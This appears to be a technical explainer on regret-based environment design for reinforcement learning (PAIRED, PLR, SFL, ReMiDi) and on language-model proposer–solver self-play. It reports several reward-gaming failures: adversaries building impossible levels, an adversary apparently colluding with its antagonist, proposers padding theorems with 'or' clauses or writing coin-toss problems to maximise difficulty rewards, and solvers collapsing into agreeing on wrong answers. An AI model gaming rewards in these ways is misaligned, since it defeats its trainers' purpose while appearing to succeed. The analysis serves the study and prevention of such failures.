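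### The PAIRED algorithm

Dennis and colleagues named their method Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design, or PAIRED. It starts with three untrained networks, one each for the protagonist, the antagonist and the adversary, and repeats the following steps:

1. The adversary builds a level $\theta$.
2. The protagonist, with policy $\pi^P$, plays the level and scores $U_\theta(\pi^P)$.
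3. The antagonist, with policy $\pi^A$, plays the same level separately and scores $U_\theta(\pi^A)$.
4. The training program estimates the regret as $U_\theta(\pi^A) - U_\theta(\pi^P)$.
5. The learning algorithm updates all three networks. The adversary and the antagonist receive the regret as their reward, and the protagonist receives the same number with its sign reversed.

The antagonist plays the same level as the protagonist, but separately, and lowers the protagonist's reward only by doing well there. This makes it the adversary's ally, since the adversary earns nothing from a level that the antagonist cannot solve.

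A single attempt is a noisy measure of ability, so in practice both agents play each level several times. The program then takes the antagonist's best score and subtracts the protagonist's average:

$$\text{regret} \approx \max_i U_\theta(\tau^A_i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} U_\theta(\tau^P_j)$$

where $\tau^A_i$ and $\tau^P_j$ are individual attempts and $N$ is the number of attempts by the protagonist. Using the antagonist's best score makes sense because one success is enough to prove that a level has a solution.

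Dennis and colleagues also tried rewarding the two agents with the ordinary maze score while still rewarding the adversary with regret. This worked better in the experiments on how complex the mazes became. They suggest that regret is a confusing signal for an agent because it changes with the performance of another agent that the first agent cannot see. For the tests on unfamiliar mazes, however, their best settings rewarded the agents with regret.

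### What the theorems guarantee

The three ways of choosing levels correspond to old rules for making decisions without knowing the probabilities. Choosing levels at random matches Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats all possibilities as equally likely. The minimax adversary matches Abraham Wald's maximin rule, which picks the option with the best worst-case score. PAIRED approximates Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule, which picks the option with the smallest worst-case regret.

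Dennis and colleagues compare these rules using small invented examples. In one of them, any score from 75 to 100 is a success and any score from −1 to 0 is a failure:

| Policy | Score on level 1 | Score on level 2 | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 100 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Level 2 is impossible to solve. Policy B is clearly better because it succeeds on the only solvable level, but maximin chooses policy A because A scores one point higher on level 2. Minimax regret chooses policy B because B's score on level 2 is only slightly below the best possible score there.

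Averaging over random levels can also favour policies that sometimes fail. In another of their examples, one policy scores 75 on all five levels, while five others each score 100 on four levels and 0 on the remaining one. Those five have the higher average, at 80. Minimax regret selects the reliable policy instead, because its largest regret is 25, against 100 for each of the others.

Their first theorem states when minimax regret can be relied on to succeed. It makes two assumptions:

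- Every possible reward is clearly a success or a failure, and the gap between the lowest success and the highest failure is wider than the spread of rewards within either group.
- Some single policy succeeds on every level where success is possible.

Under these assumptions, minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds on every solvable level. The all-round policy in the second assumption always scores within one group's spread of the best achievable score, so its regret is always smaller than the gap. A policy that fails on any solvable level has a regret at least as large as the gap on that level, so it cannot have the smallest worst-case regret.

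The maze game does not meet the first assumption. Rewards for success range from 0.1 for reaching the goal on the last permitted step to nearly 1 for reaching it at once, a spread of about 0.9, while the gap between the lowest success and a failure is 0.1. Weighting time at less than 0.5 in the formula, instead of 0.9, would satisfy the assumption. The assumptions are sufficient but not necessary, so regret may still work well in mazes, although this theorem does not guarantee it.

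The other main theorem concerns PAIRED itself. If the three learners are in a Nash equilibrium, and the antagonist and the adversary could not gain even by changing their strategies together, then the protagonist's policy is a minimax regret policy. The proof treats the antagonist and the adversary as a single player. This makes it a two-player zero-sum game, and the result follows from standard game theory.

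The assumption that the adversary and the antagonist respond jointly matters because, without it, the three learners can reach an equilibrium in which the protagonist cannot solve a simple maze. For example, the adversary might build only empty rooms, which both agents cross perfectly, while neither agent can get around a wall. If only the adversary changes and adds a wall, both agents fail and the regret stays at zero. If only the antagonist changes and learns to get around walls, it gains nothing, because there are no walls. If the two changed together, the antagonist would solve mazes that the protagonist could not, and the regret would rise.

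Without joint responses, Dennis and colleagues prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, because it could always copy the antagonist's policy and bring the regret down to zero. This guarantee is much weaker, since a poor antagonist sets a low bar. Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web*, note that if the antagonist stops improving, the adversary can no longer train the protagonist. They add that training several learners at once by gradual adjustment often fails to reach an equilibrium. Neither theorem shows that PAIRED will reach one.

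Dennis and colleagues tried two variants in which the antagonist was whichever agent was doing best, so the adversary had no fixed ally to coordinate with. Both variants still solved difficult mazes, but not as well as the original. This fits the theory, but Gur and colleagues found the reverse on websites, where the original version failed to learn, apparently because its regret estimates were too small to guide the adversary. Close cooperation between the adversary and the antagonist can also backfire if they settle on levels that merely suit the antagonist.

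### Results in mazes

Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with random levels, a minimax adversary, and a version of minimax that used populations of adversaries and agents. They trained each method five times, each time with a different random seed.

Only PAIRED kept producing mazes with longer routes as training went on. The shortest routes through the mazes its agents could solve reached an average of about 15 squares. The minimax methods did no better than random levels on this measure, and adding populations did not help.

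The researchers then tested the trained policies on mazes they had not trained on. People designed the two hardest, Labyrinth and Maze. PAIRED agents solved Labyrinth in 40% of attempts and Maze in 18%. Minimax agents solved them in 10% and 0% of attempts, and agents trained on random levels never solved Labyrinth. Each percentage comes from 50 attempts, ten by each of five trained policies, so one unusually good or bad policy could shift it considerably.

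Minimax agents solved some mazes, presumably because they picked up some skill before the adversary learned to seal the goal. An untrained adversary places its blocks more or less at random, so its early mazes often have a route.

The comparison with random levels was less fair than it looked. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021), which Michael Dennis also co-led, reports that the random mazes in the original study had at most 25 blocks, while the PAIRED adversary could use 50. When Jiang and colleagues allowed both methods 50 blocks, PAIRED did worse than random levels. Random mazes with that many blocks are complex enough to teach an agent a good deal, and after 500 million steps of training on them, agents solved almost all the test mazes.

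Jiang and colleagues also compared the methods with 25 blocks each, using ten runs instead of five. On Labyrinth, the average score was 0.3 for PAIRED, 0.2 for random levels and 0 for minimax, but the difference between PAIRED and random levels was within the margin of error. On Maze, all three averaged 0 to one decimal place. The new runs lasted 250 million steps, compared with 3 billion in the original study, so they don't show that the original PAIRED figures were wrong.

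PAIRED's advantage over minimax is better supported. In the original experiments, both adversaries built levels under the same rules, and the main difference was that minimax had no antagonist. Minimax also came last in the new runs. The evidence therefore supports regret as a remedy for impossible levels much more strongly than it supports PAIRED as an improvement on random levels.

### The hopper

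Dennis and colleagues also tested PAIRED on the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot in MuJoCo. The adversary adds a twisting force to each of the robot's joints at every time step, without seeing what the robot is doing. Under PAIRED, the protagonist and the antagonist face the same forces.

The agents first trained for 100 iterations with no adversary. The adversary's maximum force then rose over 300 iterations from 10% to 100% of the robot's strength, with no further restrictions after that. An adversary that strong can make movement impossible. If it twists a joint as hard as it can in one direction, the robot can at best cancel the force by twisting equally hard in the other, leaving no strength for hopping.

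Once the minimax adversary reached full strength, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of training. The PAIRED adversary could use the same strength but kept the task solvable, because it would have received no reward for immobilizing both agents. When the researchers changed the robot's mass and the ground's friction after training, the minimax policy performed poorly and the PAIRED policy did better.

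Minimax might have worked with carefully tuned constraints, and Dennis and colleagues acknowledge this by attributing its failure to the lack of tuning. The experiment shows that PAIRED can work without that tuning, which is useful when designers do not know how much force is too much.

### Impossible levels as a kind of exploit

Sealing off the goal closely resembles an environment exploit. The designers let the adversary place blocks freely so that it could build interesting mazes, but this freedom also let it build unsolvable ones. By doing so, the adversary achieved its stated objective, a low score for the protagonist, but defeated the purpose of the exercise. The hiders who pushed ramps out through the arena wall won in much the same way, by leaving the seekers unable to respond.

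The hiders needed a fault in the simulated physics, while the adversary used its blocks as the rules allowed. Hiders are also supposed to beat seekers, whereas the adversary was supposed to build levels that would teach the protagonist something. The minimax reward did not measure whether the levels did this. The minimax objective therefore also has a reward flaw, because a high score need not reflect the intended result.

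Designers can address this problem, like that of the hiders who ran away across an unbounded arena, by changing either the world or the reward. A path-finding check changes the world by ruling out sealed mazes, while PAIRED changes the reward and leaves the adversary free to build them. The same choice arises when language models write the tasks. In *SPADE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) reject a purely adversarial task-writer because it could make its environments unsolvable, and they estimate regret by comparing a model's scores with and without a hint.

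PAIRED gives the adversary no reward for building impossible levels, but it does not penalize them. A sealed maze earns the adversary zero regret, the same as a maze that both agents have mastered. If nearly every level an untrained adversary builds is impossible, its reward is almost always zero and it has no indication of how to change.

Dennis and colleagues suspect that this happened with another set of building rules they tried. The adversary went through the 169 squares in order and chose whether to place the agent, the goal, a block or nothing on each. Agents trained this way could solve only mazes with routes of about two squares, compared with about 15 under the usual rules. The researchers think an untrained adversary was more likely to produce impossible mazes under the square-by-square rules, and they advise designers to make sure that even random choices can lead to solvable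 levels.

Another possible explanation for the short routes is how the new rules placed the agent and the goal. An adversary choosing at random would place a little over 40 blocks under either set of rules, so the new mazes were not obviously more crowded. But under the new rules, placing the agent or the goal a second time moved it to the newly chosen square, so random choices would usually leave both in the bottom row, only a few squares apart.

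## Where regret-based level design still fails

PAIRED estimates regret by comparing the returns of two agents, a protagonist and an antagonist, on the same level. The estimate goes wrong if the adversary that designs the levels can treat the agents differently, or if the antagonist is too weak to get close to the best possible return. Even exact regret can mislead, because an agent may have high regret on a level where it has nothing left to learn.

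### An adversary that favours its ally

In the hopper experiment, the adversary chose its forces without seeing the robot, and both agents faced the same forces. Dharna and colleagues describe a less successful attempt by PAIRED's creators to use the method in robotics. In that attempt, the adversary changed the resistance of a simulated robot's joints during the episode, while the agent was learning to move. The adversary appeared to distinguish between the two agents, applying noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist and making the task easier for the antagonist. The training did not work.

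Suppose a robot scores 100 when nothing hinders it and 0 when it cannot move. An adversary that immobilizes only the protagonist gets an estimated regret of 100, even if the two agents are equally skilled. The protagonist then faces an impossible task, which is what regret was meant to prevent.

The researchers never established how the adversary distinguished the agents. Dharna and colleagues conjecture that once the two policies began to move differently, the adversary may have been able to tell from the robot's current state which agent was in control, and pushed harder in states typical of the protagonist. The antagonist might also have learned to return to states that the adversary could recognize. The researchers call this collusion, but it requires no plan or message, since training rewards both the adversary and the antagonist for anything that widens the gap between the agents.

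If the conjecture is right, hiding the robot's state from the adversary or fixing the whole level before either agent plays should solve the problem. But an adversary that can't see the robot also can't push it just as it stumbles, and being pushed then might be useful practice for the robot.

### When both agents fail

PAIRED also needs a competent antagonist. In the maze game, an agent that reaches the goal in 50 of the 250 steps allowed scores 0.82. The table uses invented scores for three mazes, two of which have a 50-step route.

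| Maze | Best possible score | Antagonist | Protagonist | Estimated regret | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solvable, but both agents fail | 0.82 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Solvable, and the antagonist does slightly better | 0.82 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.62 |

The maze that both agents fail leaves the protagonist the most room to improve, but the adversary gets no more reward for building it than for making the goal unreachable. It gets more reward for the maze where the antagonist has a small lead, so it will favor that one.

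Using the antagonist's best attempt helps only if one of its attempts succeeds. An antagonist that solves a maze one time in ten will fail four attempts in a row about 66% of the time, and the maze will then look impossible.

### Replaying levels instead of building them

Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) generates levels at random, scores each one by how the agent performs on it, and stores the highest-scoring levels in a buffer. Training then alternates between new random levels and replays from the buffer. PLR needs neither an antagonist nor a learned adversary. A related method, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to high-scoring levels, so it can build difficult ones gradually.

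Jiang and colleagues found that PLR works better if the agent learns only from replayed levels and plays new ones just to score them. They reasoned that training on random levels biases the policy towards doing well in unstructured levels rather than minimising its worst-case regret. They tested this version, Robust PLR, in a car-racing game with randomly generated tracks. On 20 copies of Formula One circuits, it clearly beat ordinary PLR despite making half as many updates to the policy. In mazes, both versions outperformed PAIRED's published results after less than a tenth of the training.

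Without an antagonist, PLR has to estimate regret from the agent's own play. One common proxy, positive value loss, averages the amounts by which results beat the critic's predictions and counts any shortfall as zero. Another, Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC), is

$$\text{MaxMC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\left(R_{\max} - V(o_t)\right)$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the agent's highest score so far on the level, $T$ is the length of the episode, and $V(o_t)$ is the score that the critic predicts from what the agent observes at step $t$.

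Both proxies depend on the critic. Suppose an agent scores 0.9 on a maze every time, but the critic, which sees only a small part of the maze, predicts 0.5 on average. MaxMC then estimates a regret of 0.4 for a maze the agent has mastered. Like PAIRED, MaxMC can also miss a solvable maze. If the agent has never solved it, $R_{\max}$ is 0, and the estimate is also 0 when the critic correctly predicts failure.

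In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested the regret proxies in a simulation of a robot navigating by lidar. They took the best agent trained with PLR and MaxMC and collected 2,500 levels, with the agent's success rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%. MaxMC showed no correlation with how much the agent could still learn from a level, and a slight correlation with how often the agent succeeded. Positive value loss did a little better, but its scores were so noisy that it also prioritized levels the agent had already solved. The researchers suspect that the critic causes the problem, because it has to assess a level from a very limited view.

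### Success rate as a measure of learnability

Rutherford and colleagues measure how much an agent can still learn from a level by its *learnability*, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate on that level. The factor $p$ is meant to capture how likely the agent is to produce a success it can learn from, and $1-p$ how much it can still improve. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, $1-p$ is also the true regret on any solvable level.

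| Success rate $p$ | Learnability $p(1-p)$ | True regret if the level is solvable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 |

Sampling for Learnability (SFL) typically tests the current policy on 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. The agent trains on a mixture of these and new random levels for 50 updates, and then the search starts again.

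They compared SFL with random levels, PLR and ACCEL in four settings: the robot task with one robot, the same task with several robots, the usual mazes, and a set of grid-world tasks with varying rules. They used more conventional tests for several robots. In the other three settings, they measured each method's success on the levels where it did worst, which for the navigation tasks came from a sample of 10,000 random solvable levels. SFL did best in all four settings, but its advantage was smaller on typical levels. With one robot, all the methods had similar success rates over the whole sample, and most did about equally well on hand-designed mazes.

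A further test suggests that the problem was the proxies rather than regret itself. Rutherford and colleagues ran SFL's procedure with $1-p$ as the score, where $p$ is the success rate, and removed all the unsolvable levels. With one robot, this version matched SFL. When they left the unsolvable levels in, it performed poorly, because an impossible level has a success rate of 0 and so gets the highest score.

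Learnability is 0 for every level the agent never solves, which rules out impossible levels. It also rules out the solvable maze that neither of PAIRED's agents solved, at least until practice on other levels lets the agent solve it occasionally. SFL also needs many extra trial runs, and Rutherford and colleagues designed it only for deterministic tasks that end in clear success or failure.

### When the worst levels have nothing left to teach

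Better estimates cannot fix every problem with regret. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) gives an example with two T-shaped mazes. The goal is in the left arm of one maze and the right arm of the other, but the agent can't see which maze it is in. It scores 1 for choosing the correct arm and −1 for choosing the wrong one.

In a T-shaped maze that hides the goal's location, an agent can do no better in the worst case than guess at random, which averages 0. An agent that knew where the goal was would score 1, so the regret is 1 in each of these mazes, and training cannot reduce it. Suppose the adversary can also build ordinary mazes, where the top score is 0.9. Regret there cannot exceed 0.9, even for an agent that fails them all. An adversary that maximizes regret will therefore keep building the T-shaped mazes, and the agent may never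 learn to solve ordinary ones. Beukman and colleagues call this *regret stagnation*.

The resulting policy still satisfies the minimax regret rule, which concerns only the worst case. Learnability does not avoid this problem either, because an agent that guesses at random solves each T-shaped maze half the time, which gives both mazes the highest possible learnability, 0.25.

Beukman and colleagues address this by applying the rule repeatedly. They first find a policy that minimizes worst-case regret. They then hold its behaviour fixed in every situation that can arise on the levels the adversary chose, remove those levels from the adversary's options, and solve the same problem on the remaining levels. Each round preserves the regret achieved on the earlier levels, and the worst regret on the rest cannot rise. In the example, the agent would keep guessing in the T-shaped mazes and go on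 to train in the ordinary ones.

ReMiDi, an algorithm based on this idea, was tested against Robust PLR. Both methods were given exact regret, so errors in estimating it could not explain the results. When the adversary could choose between T-shaped and ordinary mazes, Robust PLR trained almost entirely on the T-shaped ones and did worse than ReMiDi on ordinary test mazes.

Another test had 64 levers, only one of them correct. The adversary decided whether the agent could see which lever was correct, and hiding the answer multiplied the reward or penalty by ten. Guessing when the answer is hidden gives an average regret of about 19.7, compared with at most 2 when it is visible, so an adversary that maximizes regret always hides it. The agents trained with ReMiDi and Robust PLR both learned to guess on these levels, succeeding about one time in 64. When the answer was visible, ReMiDi's agent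 chose correctly every time, while Robust PLR's agent failed because it had almost never trained on such levels.

Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to produce stagnation, and they acknowledge that it had not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that a single policy can often do well on every level. They also point out that stagnation matters less when the regret estimates are inaccurate, so better estimates could make it more common. ReMiDi is hard to use in complicated environments because it requires knowing which sequences of events are possible on which levels.

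### Keeping the training stable

Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, trace PAIRED's poor results to two practical problems.

In one failure, the adversary settles too early on a narrow range of designs. It gets a reward only after it has built a whole level and both agents have played it, so it has little information about which of its choices mattered. In one maze experiment, it placed fewer and fewer walls as training went on.

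The protagonist can also fall behind and never catch up. In the car-racing game, the adversary found tracks that suited the antagonist, then made them simpler and simpler. After five million steps, the protagonist still could not drive round simple circular tracks that the antagonist found easy, although both agents used the same learning algorithm. The adversary had no incentive to make the tracks harder because the easy ones already produced a large gap in performance. This resembles the collusion in the robotics experiment, except that here both agents faced identical levels.

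Mediratta and colleagues added an *entropy bonus*, a reward for keeping choices varied, to all three learners. They also tried having the protagonist imitate the antagonist, or having the two imitate each other. The table shows average success rates on 12 test mazes after training on mazes with 25 blocks.

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original PAIRED | 24% |
| With the entropy bonus | 45% |
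| With the protagonist imitating the antagonist | 18% |
| With each agent imitating the other | 18% |
| With the bonus and the protagonist imitating | 59% |
| With the bonus and both imitating | 39% |
| Robust PLR | 64% |

The bonus accounts for much of the improvement, and imitation helps only when combined with it. The best version comes close to Robust PLR, and the remaining difference is within the margin of error.

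The best combination depended on the task. In the racing game, the bonus worked best when both agents also imitated each other, and this combination beat Robust PLR on the Formula One circuits. In mazes with up to 60 blocks, the bonus worked best alone. These results suggest that PAIRED needs a good deal of other tuning to perform at its best, even though it may not need carefully tuned limits on the adversary.

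Sometimes the problem is in the agent's network. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues, 2026) studied Kinetix, a large collection of simulated physics tasks. On the most complex tasks, PLR kept prioritizing levels with low learnability, which looks like regret stagnation. But the network was also deteriorating. Its weights grew, its internal representations became less varied, and its critic got worse at ranking good outcomes above bad ones.

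Obando-Ceron and colleagues limited the size of the weights and had the critic predict a probability for each range of scores instead of a single number. Agents trained with PLR, SFL and ACCEL then performed better, although the rules for choosing levels had not changed. The researchers do not claim that growing weights caused the decline. Still, the experiment shows that low learnability does not necessarily mean there is nothing left to learn from a level, since a healthier network might learn from it.

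### Estimators and level builders from 2026

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* introduces a new proxy called Maximised Negative Advantage, which looks for moments when a promising attempt goes wrong. Let $Q_k$ be the reward that the agent collects over the next $k$ steps plus the critic's prediction of what it will earn after that, both discounted. Over a stretch of $n$ steps, the estimate is

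$$G^{(n)} = \max_{0 \le k \le n} Q_k - Q_n$$

Suppose the agent's position seems to be worth 0.3 at the start, 0.7 when it finds a key, and 0.1 as it runs out of time. The estimate is then 0.6, the drop from 0.7 to 0.1. Positive value loss counts a drop like this as zero. The full score averages over the episode and over different values of $n$. It is set to zero if the agent has never solved the level, because an overoptimistic critic could otherwise make impossible levels look valuable.

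The paper combines this proxy with an adversary, DEGen, that builds each part of a maze only when it comes into the agent's view. The adversary can then receive a reward for each part as the agent explores, instead of one reward for the whole maze. The method has no antagonist that the adversary could favour.

On ordinary mazes, DEGen did about as well as the best replay methods. It beat every other method tested when the agent sometimes had to find a key and unlock a door to reach the goal, which few random mazes require. SFL did poorly on this task. DEGen's lead grew when the training mazes went from 13 squares across to 17 and 21. The new proxy also improved PLR and ACCEL. DEGen takes about four times as long to train as these methods, so it makes most sense for large environments where useful levels rarely turn up by chance.

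Another way to help the adversary is to give it more information. *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (2026) shows it a representation of the agent's current policy. This takes a lot of compute, because the agent must complete a whole round of training for each step the adversary learns from.

Maximised Negative Advantage and learnability both give a score of zero to levels that the agent has never solved. Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore send the agent back to these levels in *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning*. They study tasks in which the agent only has to avoid failure, such as driving without crashing in different weather. Some settings, such as a high starting speed in an extreme snowstorm, may make a crash unavoidable, and the designers do not know in advance which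 ones do.

Feasibility-Guided Exploration trains a classifier to estimate which levels are possible. In a deterministic simulation, one safe run proves a level is possible, whereas a crash may only mean the policy is not good enough yet. The method therefore treats successes as more reliable evidence than failures. The agent trains on a mixture of ordinary levels, levels it once solved but now handles badly, and levels the classifier currently marks as impossible. Some practice on the levels marked impossible is bound to be wasted, but a success on one would show that the classifier was wrong.

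In MuJoCo tasks, the resulting policies stayed safe on over 50% more of the difficult levels than policies from the best existing method. The comparison included PAIRED, PLR, ACCEL and SFL. In one task, a hopping robot had to avoid falling through a small gap between two platforms. The new method eventually concentrated a third of its training on the gap, and the robot learned to recover there. The safety rates leave out any solvable level that every tested method failed, because So and colleagues counted a level as possible only if at least one of those methods had solved it. Another limitation is that the method assumes a deterministic simulation.

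A success rate of zero may also mean that the agent was not trying to solve the level. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) had a language model write new levels for Craftax, a survival and exploration game, and used learnability to choose which existing levels it should build on. Craftax also rewards eating and gathering materials. Agents collected these easy rewards and ignored the goal of the level, which made the level look too hard. Mitsides and colleagues therefore added a bonus for reaching the goal, worth at least twice what the agent was earning on average in the main game. Their agents scored 17% more in Craftax than those trained with the best competing method, and won some late-game fights that agents trained with the other methods never won.

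## Task-setting language models that produce useless problems

In language-model self-play, a *proposer* writes problems, such as maths or programming tasks, and a *solver* tries to answer them. One model often plays both roles under different instructions. This could reduce the need for human-written problems, which are expensive to produce. But most of these systems reward the proposer for difficulty, and a problem can be difficult without being useful. Proposers can therefore write *degenerate tasks*, which earn the proposer a reward but which the solver learns nothing from.

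### The proposer-solver loop

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained one language model in both roles, using problems about short Python programs. In one type of problem, the solver sees a program and an input and has to predict the output. A round of training goes as follows:

1. The proposer sees a few earlier problems and writes a program and an input, with instructions to make them different.
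2. Python runs the program, which weeds out programs that fail and gives the correct output for the rest.
3. The solver attempts the problem several times, and Python checks its answers.
4. The solver earns a reward for each correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on the *solve rate* $s$, the fraction of attempts that succeeded.
5. The learning algorithm updates the model using both rewards.

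The proposer's reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 - s & \text{if } 0 < s < 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \end{cases}$$

Many later systems use this reward or a variant of it. The reward is zero for impossible problems, which a minimax adversary would choose. The loop can also work well. Zhao and colleagues raised the average maths scores of two seven-billion-parameter models by 10.9 and 15.2 percentage points without using any human-written problems.

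### Why an awkward problem can pay best

Suppose the solver makes $n$ independent attempts at a problem, each with probability $p$ of success. The proposer's expected reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = (1 - p) - (1 - p)^n$$

The first term rewards difficulty, and the second removes the reward when every attempt fails. With eight attempts, the expected reward peaks at about 0.65, when the solver succeeds 26% of the time. The table uses invented success rates for four statements that a solver might have to prove.

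| Statement | Chance of success per attempt | Proposer's expected reward | Value as practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 0% | 0 | None |
| Simple | 90% | 0.10 | Little |
| Useful step towards a harder theorem | 50% | 0.50 | High |
| The simple one, padded with irrelevant clauses | 25% | 0.65 | Little |

The padded statement earns a higher reward than the useful one, although its mathematics is still easy. The solver fails more often only because it has to find the relevant part among the padding.

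Some worthless problems could keep earning the proposer a high reward indefinitely. For example, a proposer might write a program that scrambles a number through thousands of steps and then prints one of four letters. The solver cannot carry out such a long calculation, so it guesses and is right about a quarter of the time, which is close to the success rate that earns the proposer the most reward. A useful problem earns less as the solver gets better at it, but practice won't improve these guesses. Learnability had the same weakness in the T-shaped mazes that hid the goal.

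Changing the shape of the reward does not stop task-setting models from producing useless problems. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) uses the reward $1 - |2s - 1|$, where $s$ is the solve rate. This peaks at a solve rate of 50%, so a question that amounts to a coin toss would earn the maximum. *CompassPlay* (2026) points out that equally difficult tasks can differ in their training value, but a reward based only on the solve rate scores them the same.

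Problems can also be too superficial to be useful. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model to plant bugs in real software and then repair them in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*. With basic instructions, the bugs became one-line changes that gave the solver little to learn from. Instructions to remove large pieces of code or undo past changes produced better bugs.

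### Theorems full of "or"

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) observed a proposer drift towards useless problems over a long training run. They trained a model to prove as many as possible of 3,323 theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. In each round, the solver attempted every theorem eight times. For each theorem the solver had not yet proved, the proposer wrote a simpler, related one as practice.

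The proposer's basic reward was again $1 - s$. The proposer received no reward for practice theorems that the solver never proved, or for the easiest 30% in each batch. With this reward alone, the proposer began writing many more theorems that the solver could sometimes prove after about 4 million model outputs, but their conclusions had become long lists of alternatives joined by "or". Over 80% eventually had this form, compared with under 10% of the original theorems, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the original length.

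A statement of the form "A or B or C" is true if any one of its parts is true, so the solver needs to prove only one. Finding a provable part in a long list may take several attempts, which makes the problem look suitably hard. Lean's checker accepts these statements because they are valid and the proofs are correct.

Bailey and colleagues added a third role, the *guide*, to score the practice theorems. The guide is a copy of the starting model that does not learn during self-play. It gives up to 5 points for relevance to the unproved theorem, up to 2 for a simple conclusion and 1 for no redundant assumptions. A theorem with a highly complex conclusion, such as one with several unrelated alternatives, scores zero overall. The proposer's reward is the guide's score multiplied by $1 - s$, so such a theorem earns nothing however hard it is.

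With the guide, the practice theorems stayed about as short as the originals. For one theorem about side lengths, the guided proposer wrote a version that assumed an order for the sides, a natural step in a proof by cases, while the unguided proposer wrote a convoluted list of alternatives.

The baseline was a solver trained only on the original theorems. Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to estimate where each method would level off, and the guided system's estimated limit was 7% higher than the baseline's. After 200 rounds, the guided system's seven-billion-parameter solver had proved more theorems than a related 671-billion-parameter model proved with four attempts at each. It also proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that the baseline never proved, but it had an advantage in that comparison because the guided system ran for twice as long.

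The guide seems to have contributed little of this gain, since the estimated limit was 67.1% of the theorems with it and 65.5% without it. The guided system's estimate varied by about 1.1 points when the researchers refitted its curve to random halves of the data, a check that does not account for differences between training runs. Still, the guided version was ahead throughout training.

Showing the proposer the unproved theorems mattered more than the guide. Without the guide, the proposer did clearly better than the baseline if it was shown the theorems, and no better if it wasn't. The unguided proposer that was shown the theorems also did better than a proposer that never learned, whose problems the solver soon mastered. The drift towards "or" therefore wasted training but did not ruin the solver.

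### Collapse without a filter

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) found a more serious failure, in which solvers lost almost all their ability. They separately tested the loop's rewards and the filter that decides which problems enter the training data. The filter admits a program only if it runs successfully and gives the same output twice.

The experiments used two tasks. In one, the solver predicted the output of Python programs, as in *Absolute Zero*. The other used an invented language with 15 operations, in which every valid expression gives a single whole number.

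Some solvers earned rewards for matching the true output, and others for agreement, the share of 16 attempts that gave the same answer. The proposer's reward was 1 minus the solver's accuracy, judged against either the true output or the output the proposer claimed. Before training, accuracy was about 14% on Python and 53% on the small language.

| Filter | Proposer judged by | Solver rewarded for | Accuracy on Python | Accuracy on the small language |
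|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 71% | 61% |
| On | True output | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Its own claim | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Its own claim | True output | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Its own claim | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

Every Python run without the filter collapsed. A solver rewarded for agreement can earn the maximum by always giving the same answer, even a wrong one. Within about 200 steps, these solvers agreed almost perfectly and were almost always wrong. Solvers rewarded for true outputs failed because their training data filled up with programs whose output depended on random hashing, how decimals were displayed, or side effects, so there was often no stable answer to learn.

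In the small language, whose programs cannot have unstable outputs, solvers rewarded for true outputs stayed near their starting accuracy without a filter. Pu and colleagues conclude that the language itself served as a filter. However, each of these test scores comes from only 150 problems, so differences of a few points mean little.

Without a filter, Python solvers rewarded for agreement among their attempts collapsed faster when the proposer was judged by true outputs than when it was judged by its own claims. Pu and colleagues explain that true outputs steer the proposer towards clean, well-structured programs, for which the solver's attempts can quickly converge on one answer. Since nothing rewards the right answer, the solver learns to produce matching answers whether or not they are correct.

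This explanation is uncertain. Pu and colleagues write elsewhere that agreement is easiest on ambiguous tasks, which is hard to reconcile with clean tasks leading to collapse fastest. On the small language, the solver whose proposer had true answers also ended with higher accuracy (38% against 18%), though final accuracy does not measure how quickly collapse happens.

The researchers also let a fixed share of rejected programs through the filter, with the solver rewarded for agreement and the proposer judged by its own claims. At 5%, the gap between agreement and accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on the Python test barely changed. Test accuracy was still 65% when 20% of the rejected programs got through, but fell to 0.4% when 40% did. Even then, the average over a broader set of tests was slightly above its starting value, so that average alone would not have shown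 the collapse.

### Partial credit in a physics simulator

A problem's apparent difficulty can also be an artifact of how answers are scored. In *PhysEvolve*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) first tried the *Absolute Zero* approach with a physics simulator in place of Python. The proposer designed a scene with solid objects, the simulator ran it, and the solver answered questions about quantities such as an object's later position or starting velocity. Close answers earned partial credit, because otherwise nearly every early attempt would have scored zero.

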